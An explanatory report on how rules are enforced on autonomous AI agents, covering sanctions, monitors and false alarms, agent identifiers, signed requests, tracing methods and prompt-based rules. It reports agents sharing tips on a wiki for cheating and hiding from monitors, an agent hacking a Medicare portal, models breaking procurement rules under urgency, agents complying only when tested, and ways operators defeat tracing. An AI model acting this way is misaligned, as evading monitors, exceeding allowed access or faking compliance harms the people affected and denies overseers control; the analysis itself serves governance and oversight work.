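# Enforcing rules on autonomous agents, from software limits to physical restriction

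## What it means to enforce a rule on an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a software system or machine that pursues a task over several steps and acts on the world with limited human supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent" and finds four underlying properties, each a matter of degree: autonomy (acting without step-by-step direction), efficacy (having an effect on the environment), goal complexity and generality. Its scale for autonomy runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that works with no oversight. Enforcement becomes a distinct problem around the middle of that scale, once nobody approves each action before it happens.

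A company might give a purchasing agent its payment credentials and the job of keeping the office stocked, but tell it to spend no more than $500 on one order without a manager's approval. The agent compares prices, fills in order forms and pays. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an existing example of such an agent, OpenAI's Operator, which can use a web browser to compare products and buy them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count a self-driving Waymo car as an AI agent. A driverless taxi has to obey traffic law as it carries passengers through a city. Unlike a bad order, which the company can often cancel, a collision can't be undone.

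Every agent has a developer and an operator. The developer is the company or person that builds the agent or the model inside it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. These are usually different firms for the purchasing agent, but one company may fill both roles for the taxi. The taxi's passenger is neither. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, warns in its 2026 framework for agentic AI that several actors may be involved in an agent's lifecycle, which spreads accountability thin.

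A rule states what an agent must or must not do, and under what conditions. An agent complies when its conduct fits the rule, whatever the reason. Enforcement is what people, or programs acting for them, do to make compliance more likely and to limit the damage when an agent does not comply. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, uses a stricter definition from the study of human institutions, in which a norm prescribes conduct and becomes a rule only when someone adds a formal sanction for non-compliance. By that definition, the $500 limit in the purchasing agent's instructions is only a norm. This is a fair warning about written instructions, but the definition is a little too narrow, because a payment card that declines every charge above $500 enforces the limit without punishing anybody.

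### Barriers, fines and guards

The declined card is an example of regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible. The alternative is to leave the action possible and impose a sanction, a cost or loss of standing, on whoever takes it. The distinction comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, meaning systems of programs governed by explicit rules. (That literature mostly says "norm" where this account says "rule".)

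King's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Governing Governance* (2016), explains enforcement using the example of a train. A barrier at the station keeps anyone without a ticket off the platform. If there is no barrier, a passenger can board without paying but then owes a fine. If they refuse to pay it, a guard throws them off the train.

A fine works only if the passenger pays or someone can take the money, whereas a guard can remove the passenger without their agreement. So a system that begins with penalties usually needs something close to a barrier as a last resort for those who ignore them.

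Enforcing a rule also requires an enforcer that does its job. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a small program. An agent called alice has three seconds to finish a task. If it misses the deadline without an emergency to excuse it, it incurs a fine, which a second agent, bob, has two seconds to apply. The penalty for bob if it fails is removal from the system, but the example assigns nobody to remove it. The sequence eventually has to end in a mechanism that works without another agent's obedience.

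Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, put the difference between the two methods in exact terms. They model a system as a set of states with transitions between them, so that every possible history of the system is a path from the initial state. A rule then has four parts:

(cond; Z(φ); d; san)

Here cond is the condition that brings the rule into force, Z is either an obligation or a prohibition, φ is what it obliges or prohibits, d is the deadline, and san is the sanction. Regimentation closes all the paths that violate the rule, while sanctioning leaves them open and attaches san to them. For the purchasing agent, cond would be "placing an order without approval", Z(φ) would forbid a total above $500, d would never arrive, and san might be a week's suspension.

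King gives two reasons not to block every bad action. The barrier often can't be built, and some situations call for breaking the rule, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. Researchers in this field also tend to treat the agent's lost autonomy as a drawback in itself. That seems less persuasive for commercial software, because a company has no reason to value its purchasing agent's autonomy for its own sake. The company's loss from a hard limit is the blocked $520 order for the part that would have got the heating working again. A runtime gate is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action and allows it, changes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Referring doubtful cases can reduce such losses.

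Sanctions handle exceptions more easily, because someone can look at the circumstances before deciding what to impose. But a sanction comes after the violation, so if a taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the penalty cannot undo the cyclist's injuries.

### The agent, its operator and its infrastructure

An enforcer can act on the agent, its operator or the infrastructure the agent needs. Acting on the purchasing agent itself means pausing it, rewriting its instructions or retraining its model. Acting on the operator means suing, fining or suspending the company. Acting on the infrastructure means going to the bank that issued the card, the shop that hosts the account or the cloud provider that runs the servers. With the taxi, a stop command applies to the vehicle, a permit condition applies to the company, and a locked depot gate keeps the vehicle from its charger.

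Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction with an analogy from road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the driver's surroundings. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others, such as records that tie an agent to a legal identity. They exclude systems that merely keep an agent running, such as cloud computing. Those systems also matter for enforcement. An AI cannot run without computing power, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), and this is true whatever its goals are.

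The law mostly aims at people and companies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI agent traditionally cannot be held responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood and intent. The paper sets out one way to divide the duties among people instead. The developer could be required to make sure the agent follows the law, the deployer could be liable even without fault if the agent breaks it, and the user could have a duty not to use illegal agents. The operator is appealing to hold responsible because it has a name, an address and usually some money. But it may be abroad, insolvent or impossible to find, and Arbel and colleagues add that even a careful operator cannot foresee or watch everything its agent does.

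Targeting infrastructure is the least precise of these options. A bank can cancel a card without knowing which program misused it or why, but every other program that relied on the card can then no longer pay with it, including the ones that broke no rule.

### Why tools made for people fit badly

Human punishment is based on the assumption that the offender remains the same person, remembers the penalty and has something to lose, but none of this can safely be assumed about software.

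Copying makes it hard to decide which agent to penalise. An operator can run one agent as twenty copies, and some agents can start copies of themselves. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, leaving Betty free to continue. Whether a penalty should target one agent or a group therefore depends on which agents share goals. Twenty copies of a purchasing agent might count as one agent or as twenty, and their outward behaviour may not show which.

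Memory is just as unreliable. Chan and colleagues define an agent instance as the model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. Suppose the company suspends one instance for a week and records the reason in its history. People remember their speeding tickets, but if the company deletes this instance and starts another, the new one will have no record of the penalty unless somebody copies it across.

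The purchasing agent spends a great deal of money but currently owns none of it, so a fine on the agent is a fine on the company. Arbel and colleagues propose changing this by creating a new kind of legal entity, owned by humans and run by AIs, which could hold assets in its own name and lose them in court.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds problems with all the usual ways of holding human agents to their duties. Ending the relationship may be too disruptive when the agent runs something important, and it may fail if the agent can resist shutdown. Legal penalties and loss of reputation depend on the agent valuing money, freedom or a good name, and AI agents do not value these by default. Giving them such values could backfire, since an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about deterrence, arguing that a competent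 goal-directed system will avoid whatever gets in the way of its goals.

A penalty that works on an agent may not work on its operator, who can retire that agent and register a "new" one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses ways to address this, such as permanent records of which agent created which, or a reputation that new agents inherit from their creators. These work only if banks, shops and other agents check the record before dealing with a new agent.

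The driverless taxi avoids some of these difficulties because it has a body, a number plate and an owner with a bank account, and nobody can copy a car overnight. But the same version of its driving software may steer every car in the fleet, so impounding one taxi leaves any fault in that software in the other cars.

### From a stated rule to a reviewed decision

Enforcement is a chain of steps, and different people or programs may carry out each one. The table follows two invented violations through it.

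| Step | Purchasing agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | The company forbids orders above $500 without approval | The police close a street to traffic |
| Notice a violation | An accountant finds a $900 charge | An officer sees a taxi drive past the tape |
| Identify the agent | A payment log shows which of several agents used the card | The number plate leads to the operator, and the car's log to the software version |
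| Choose a response | The company suspends that agent's right to pay | The regulator warns the operator |
| Raise the response if it fails | The bank cancels the card | The regulator restricts the operator's permit |
| Review the decision | A manager checks the facts, the suspension and the limit itself | The operator contests the finding, or the police redraw the closure |

Regimentation reduces the steps needed for enforcement as long as it works, because a blocked order leaves no violation to notice. If a barrier fails, enforcement depends on the remaining steps, which someone must have prepared in advance.

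Yan and colleagues describe a similar process with five parts. A Detector identifies actions that the rules cover, an Evaluator decides whether they break a rule and which sanction fits, an Executor applies the sanction, a Controller monitors whether sanctions work, and a Legislator revises the rules and sanctions based on experience. A central authority, other agents acting as police, or the agent itself can do this work.

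The model has no separate step for identifying agents. The example with alice and bob does not need one because every program has a known name, but a shop that receives an order over the internet cannot rely on knowing which program sent it. The model also has no appeal process. The Controller checks whether sanctions change behaviour, but it does not check whether the Evaluator blamed the right agent, which is what an operator who has lost a permit will mainly care about.

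Review also has to cover the rule itself. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour and a fine of 10,000 euros for exceeding it. The designer wants no car to stay on the road for more than 35 minutes, but at 15 kilometres an hour the trip takes 40. A reviewer who counted only violations could miss this problem, because there might be none even though every car stays too long. Raising the limit to 20 would cut the trip to 30 minutes. Cutting the fine to 5 euros would also help, but only because more drivers would then break the rule.

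## Detecting violations and identifying the agent responsible

An accountant who reads every card statement will notice a $900 charge. Reading every record no longer works when an agent takes thousands of actions a day, many on other companies' systems and some through other agents it started. Someone then has to decide what to record, what counts as suspicious, and how to trace a suspicious action to whoever is responsible.

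### What a monitor receives and what it misses

A monitor is a person or program that compares an agent's conduct with a rule. Its best evidence is usually the operator's action log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that whenever one agent hands a task to another, the log should record who asked whom, what the task was, which permission covered it, when it happened and how it ended. Network traffic shows which servers an agent contacted and how often, but it is weaker evidence because encryption usually hides the content. Victims can report harm that occurs outside the operator's systems, though their reports come late and rarely name an agent.

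Different parties hold the records needed to identify the agent responsible. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the company hosting a model has a record of every request and the account behind it, but not of what the agent did next. The victim knows what happened but can't tell which account the agent belongs to.

Checking an action against a rule is easy when the rule sets a number, such as a $500 limit. For a rule like "do not pester customers", a program has to estimate how likely each message is to break the rule, and somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more violations but flags more acceptable messages.

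Many monitors judge each action separately, so they can miss violations that consist of a sequence of actions. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give the example of a $4,800 transfer. One is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting up a payment to stay under a reporting threshold. A monitor with no memory would approve all five, so Marín and Chaudhary propose keeping a history of actions and searching it for such patterns.

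Marín and Chaudhary also want to catch drift, a gradual change in what an agent does. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the recent share of each type of action and Q is its earlier share, the usual form is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all types. Suppose refunds used to make up 2% of an agent's actions and now make up 10%. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.98), or about 0.084, where zero would mean no change. The designer picks the level that triggers an alert. A high figure shows only that the agent's behaviour has changed, perhaps because customers are returning Christmas presents in January. Marín and Chaudhary have built this system but have not yet measured how well it works.

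Keeping a separate history for each agent still won't reveal a violation spread over several agents. If five agents run by different operators each send $4,800 once to the same account, every history contains a single ordinary payment. The receiving bank could spot the pattern by grouping payments by destination, but the operators would have to pool their records to see it. Operators often can't follow communications even among their own agents. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents.

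Agents may also communicate where nobody is monitoring them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents under evaluation at OpenAI spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Outside researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to them. Because a single wiki edit looks harmless, a monitor inside OpenAI would have had to work out what the edits were for. The activity was obvious on the wiki itself, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

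### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and one in 1,000 breaks a rule. If the monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful actions, it will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones each day.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
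| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are real, or about 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of actions that break a rule, r the share of violations the monitor catches and f the share of lawful actions it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take about 114 people working eight hours each. Catching every violation would barely help, because the share of alerts that are real would only rise to 9.1%. The false alarm rate matters much more. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would make almost half the alerts real.

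Another option is to run a second monitor on whatever the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 902 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so 90% are real. Independence is a big assumption, because two language models with similar training will probably misclassify many of the same messages. Concentrating on riskier actions may be safer. If one in 50 large payments breaks a rule, about two-thirds of the original monitor's alerts on those payments are real.

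An alert therefore justifies checking the log, or perhaps holding a payment for a few minutes. If every alert in the original example triggered an automatic penalty, more than nine in ten penalties would fall on lawful conduct.

### Identifiers and signed requests

Once a monitor has found a real violation, someone has to work out which agent committed it. Aircraft carry tail numbers that lead to their maintenance and incident records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar ID for each instance of an AI system. It would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as the name of the company running the system or a list of earlier incidents. If an instance created others, their IDs could link back to it, so an investigator could discover, for example, that five agents that each made a transfer all came from one parent.

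Existing tools can only partly identify the agent responsible for a violation. A shop can recognise an agent by its access token, but the token doesn't link the agent to what it did at another shop. Internet addresses are unreliable identifiers because they change and several users may share one.

An ID is also useless if anyone can fake it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider three attacks. Encrypted connections guard against someone altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures guard against someone inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable issuer. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent, the issuer has to bind the ID to the agent's actual output. They recommended only limited experiments, in which a payment service might slow down agents without IDs but still serve them.

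By late 2026 the web had the beginnings of a system for signing requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft protocol for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
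2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log, limit or block the agent under that address.

Signing messages is a clear improvement on the old method, in which a program announces its own name and anyone can copy it. But a valid signature only shows that someone with a key published at a given address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The key belongs to the provider, so a shop may learn which company's agent placed an order but not which customer the agent was working for.

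The protocol also has practical weaknesses. A minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. It has no mechanism for revoking a stolen key, which may keep working on a website until that site refreshes its stored copy. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, but an agent that has been banned can abandon its address and set up another.

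Some companies already use the protocol. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks these signatures, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog. The explainer gives April 2026 as the IETF group's target for submitting its specifications, but the protocol was still a working draft in September.

A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a machine-readable card describing an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The agent's provider would supply this information itself, so the card would be more like a business card than an entry in a vehicle register. Independent certification could add assurance, but Chan and colleagues note in their later paper on agent infrastructure that TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites. One study found that the certified sites were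 less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

### Recording who delegated what

Identifying the agent that acted does not show who authorized it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the owner issue a signed credential that names the agent, lists its permissions and sets an expiry date. The owner can revoke the credential before that date. For example, a company could authorize its purchasing agent to place orders of up to $500 until 31 December.

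Identifying the agent responsible is harder when agents delegate work. A company's purchasing agent might ask a price-comparison agent to find a desk, and that agent might ask a checkout agent to buy it. If the checkout agent pays $900, the shop's records may show only the checkout agent. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every log entry include the whole chain back to the person who made the original request. The entry would also name the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool it used and the rules the system checked. An agent may do only what every permission along the chain allows. If the company allowed $500 but the price-comparison agent passed on authority for only $200, the checkout agent may spend up to $200.

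Methods for tracing an agent's action to the person who authorised it are still mostly at the design stage. *AI Identity* argues that no protocol can yet prove who authorised an action by an agent three or four steps down a chain of delegation. Solving that would require proof of authorisation at every step and limits that no agent in the middle can widen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports part of this approach. It calls for credentials that cover specified permissions, expire, and cannot be transferred by the agent that holds them. It also calls for organisations to renew the checks behind a credential when the model inside an agent changes, and to decide in advance what happens to the credential if an agent keeps running after its user has logged off.

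Logs are weak evidence if the party under suspicion can edit them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a receipt for each action, signed by both the agent and the service that checked the action. Each receipt refers to the exact credential and version of the rules in force at the time, and goes into a record that nobody can alter without detection. An auditor could then repeat the check months later and compare the results. The method relies on nobody having stolen the signing keys. It is also not designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A receipt might show that a $400 order was within the rules even though a malicious web page had tricked the agent into placing it.

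### Number plates and drone broadcasts

Vehicles have had a similar ID system for more than a century. A passer-by can learn little from a number plate, but the authorities can look it up in a register and find the person or company responsible for the car. Plates can be stolen or copied, as agent IDs can. Their great advantage is that the law requires them, so a car without one is already suspicious.

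In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule requires most drones that need registration to continuously broadcast an identifier, their position, altitude and speed, and the location of the control station. A drone with an add-on broadcast module sends its take-off point instead of the operator's current location. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. The public can't look up the owner's name from the identifier, but the agency can, and it can share the name with the police.

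If a police officer sees a drone over a stadium and receives no broadcast from it, the drone is either exempt from the broadcast rule or breaking it. A website can't draw a similar conclusion from an unsigned request, because most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn against treating a missing signature as evidence about the sender. Websites could change this by requiring signatures for payments or new accounts, but they would then also turn away legitimate programs that have never adopted signing.

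The broadcast identifies a drone and helps the police find a pilot who is nearby. It is less helpful if the drone flies itself and the faulty software came from a company on another continent. An investigator would still need the drone's logs to find out which software made the decision.

### Tracing an agent without an identifier

Some agents will carry no ID, or a false one. About half the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This was a helpful clue, but anyone could have chosen those names. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene, according to Chocron and colleagues.

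One proposal is to trace an agent through the company that hosts its model. An authorised investigator plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as a reference code in a reply to a scam message. The agent passes the text to its model, and the host searches its logs from a narrow period for that text to find the account that sent it.

In tests on conversations and hacking exercises, this search found every planted code that reached the model. A dishonest operator can defeat it by having another program rewrite all incoming text. The investigator can respond by planting a secret combination of broader features, such as particular topics and writing habits, which tend to survive rewording. In one test on synthetic conversations, the investigator planted five features, and the host counted a conversation as a match if it found at least three. The host recognised 96.4% of the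 marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others.

The 1.5% false-match rate creates the same base-rate problem as the alerts. If 10,000 other conversations are active during the search period, about 150 of them will match. A stricter test, with nine planted features and at least six matches required, cuts the false matches to about 20 but finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. A list of 20 suspects gives an investigator a good place to start, but it is far too inaccurate to justify automatic suspension.

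Operators can evade detection. When an operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote each one it found, recognition in the first test fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. But heavy filtering also makes the agent less effective. In a set of hacking exercises, a filter designed to remove planted codes reduced the agent's success rate from 46% to 9%. An easier way to evade detection is to run a downloaded model on one's own computers, where no host can search the logs.

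### The Medicare breach and the duty to report

Sometimes the developer knows whose agent was responsible, but the victim hears nothing for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and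 training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

The email came 83 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. The first delay is partly a monitoring problem, because with billions of runs to review, even one false alarm per million produces thousands of alerts. The second is harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", but the company could have sent a provisional warning in the meantime.

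It also sent the email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived, and the government was responsible for some of that delay.

The direct harm seems to have been small. ITPro reported that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private or financial data about individuals. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had left a way back in, or if criminals had found the same weakness that summer.

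OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their discretion and they would welcome a legal duty to do it, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported.

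A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. Australia already requires firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that the new rules for AI companies may be similar. A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have brought the news forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have affected the first 54 days. A duty that begins only when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason not to look hard for incidents, so a reporting rule should be paired with a monitoring requirement. Leniency for prompt reports might also help. Australia's plans include some protection for companies that report on time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

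The law also has to define what counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, as Nolan explains. OpenAI reported the German wiki case to the European Commission, though the Commission would not say when. But the EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits neither category neatly. Agents that teach each other to evade monitors are a warning worth reporting, even if nobody has lost data yet.

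### The privacy cost

Measures that make agents easier to trace also make their users easier to trace. An agent's records might show which doctor its user contacted, what they bought and which newspaper they sent documents to. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and inhibit unusual ideas. IDs could also help attackers, who could use a leaked log to find agents that handle a lot of money and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit.

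The usual response to privacy concerns is to separate the identifier from the name, as number plates do. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, as an internet provider may give subscriber details to criminal investigators. An ID could also confirm that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming them. Meunier and Major advise against tying signing keys to individuals and suggest tying them to a company or role instead.

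These measures help, but the intermediary becomes an attractive target for hackers and governments. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also point out that it is hard to stop someone who has obtained a user's identity from passing it on. They would consider attaching user identities only in high-stakes settings, such as a company's use of AI to control critical infrastructure. That seems right, because a shop selling a desk needs to know that somebody will pay and that a court could find them if necessary, and neither requires publishing the buyer's name.

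In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a US appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the Remote ID rule for drones, reasoning that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drones during flight. The argument is weaker for a digital agent because its activity, unlike a drone's flight, is not in public view and may include reading its user's medical records.

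Chocron and colleagues avoid constant identification by searching only after an incident and keeping the search inside the model's host. An official could still use their method for surveillance by planting a code on a dissident website and asking the host which accounts' agents had read it. To guard against this, they propose accepting only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, and limiting and recording those requests. These safeguards depend on the host being willing to refuse a government and legally allowed to do so.

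## Instructions and stop signals that rely on cooperation

The easiest way to enforce a rule on an agent is to tell it the rule and rely on it to comply. A company can write a $500 limit into its purchasing agent's instructions in a minute, and a website owner can post a notice requesting that agents keep out. Neither step blocks or penalises violations, so the result depends on whether the agent complies. In tests, compliance has ranged from perfect to none.

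### Rules written in the prompt

A clear order works well when nothing conflicts with it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's procurement assistant. The prompt included a legal rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from vendors certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 for an order of printer toner, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery. When the prompt gave the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models recommended a certified vendor every time.

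Small changes to the prompt reduced compliance. When the prompt only stated that the regulation existed, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the researchers kept the command but added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine only matched the extra cost of the certified vendor, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Across all the wordings and fines in the main test, the best model complied 89.5% of the time and the worst 43.5%.

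Urgency reduced compliance the most. With the neutral wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the user cited a deadline, although a few had complied almost as rarely without one. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, brought one model back to 100% compliance and left the other eleven between 0% and 45%. Many models also broke the rule when a manager authorised them to ignore it, even though a manager can't waive a state regulation.

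In 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and recommended an uncertified vendor anyway, so a monitor that read the reasoning would catch most of them. But these models only made recommendations in a chat, and an agent that places the order itself leaves people less time to object.

Reminding agents to respect copyright also reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked agents to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and slide decks. Half the pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and each file's metadata showed which. Without a reminder, the proprietary models chose copyrighted pictures in roughly 40% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking one picture at random. A reminder cut this to between 10% and 18%. People who received the same reminder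 almost never chose a copyrighted picture, though each human figure comes from only about 15 people.

The researchers then read 100 of the agents' violations. In about 45%, the agent had never opened the metadata. An instruction to check the copyright field before choosing a picture might therefore work better than a general appeal to respect the law.

### Training agents to follow the law

Other text that an agent reads can weaken the effect of an instruction in its prompt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build obedience to the law into the agent itself, so that it refuses to act illegally even when its operator would benefit. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their operators and break the law whenever it helps and they expect to get away with it. The duty would cover core criminal and constitutional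 law and basic tort law, but perhaps not every minor regulation. The paper also argues that programmers no longer need to translate a few statutes into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can already read laws as written and reason about them.

Their case is strongest for agents used by governments. They imagine an AI agent that runs a prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's treatment. The prisoner could sue a human warden for this, but US civil rights law allows such suits only against a "person", which the agent is not, and the state may be immune. Because the prisoner has so little remedy afterwards, it matters much more that the agent refuses in the first place.

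Agents won't behave this way by default. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will do what its operator intends, and one that always did would still break the law if its operator wanted it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tested whether agents break EU law while handling harmless requests, found that current training doesn't make agents as reliable as the law requires.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable. Spanish investment funds, for example, can already be liable for fines in their own name even though they are not legal persons. The technical side is more doubtful because an agent might learn "performative compliance", obeying the law when it detects a test and breaking it when oversight weakens. This is a serious problem because the proposal would require a developer or operator to demonstrate that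 an agent follows the law before deploying it in a high-stakes role. Monitoring would have to continue after the agent passed.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. A purchasing agent with a $500 limit could split a $900 order in two and still obey the letter. An agent that follows the spirit has to understand what the limit is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the problem of teaching an agent human values, which the law was supposed to avoid. The objection seems strongest for technical rules with loopholes and is weaker for theft or fraud, where the wording and purpose of the law rarely conflict.

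Participants at a 2025 meeting in Cambridge raised other objections, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Agents that never bend a rule might apply privacy laws far more strictly than legislators intended. Placing duties on the agent might draw attention away from its developer. An agent with duties might also need some rights, such as a right to appeal, before a court could fairly decide that it had broken the law. Some participants thought that making private companies liable for their agents would give those companies enough incentive to behave, but few disputed that liability would restrain AI agents working for governments less than it restrains human officials.

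### robots.txt and similar notices

The owner of a website cannot control the prompts or training of the agents that visit it, but can post instructions for them. The best-known format is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. It was proposed in 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, as Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *terms.txt*. A compliant program reads the file first and skips the listed pages, but the file does not stop the server from sending them to a program that requests them. A site can also set rules for particular programs by name, though these fail if a program gives a false name.

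Newer formats let a site state its preferences in more detail but don't force anyone to follow them. The IETF is drafting a vocabulary that separates uses such as search and AI training, but the working group's charter excludes enforcement. Chowdhury proposes a file that also lists prices and conditions. The file only explains the restrictions, which a server enforces by refusing unsigned requests for protected pages.

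Programs follow these notices selectively. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a complete ban. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested AI services that fetch a page to answer a user's question. They set up their own websites, asked the services about pages on them and logged every request. Anthropic's fetching program almost always read robots.txt before requesting pages. The researchers saw no request for robots.txt from OpenAI's program or from xAI's, which presents itself as an ordinary web browser.

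OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page. This view has some merit, since the file was written for programs that crawl the web unattended, and people don't check it before they open a link. Anthropic makes no such exception. But the study can't show how well Anthropic's program obeys a ban, because the test file allowed every program to read every page.

Chen and colleagues also tested Retry-After, a header that an overloaded server can use to request that a program wait before trying again. No service acted on it. When the server returned an endless loop of redirects, xAI's program followed between 57 and 77 of them.

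### Asking an agent to leave at login

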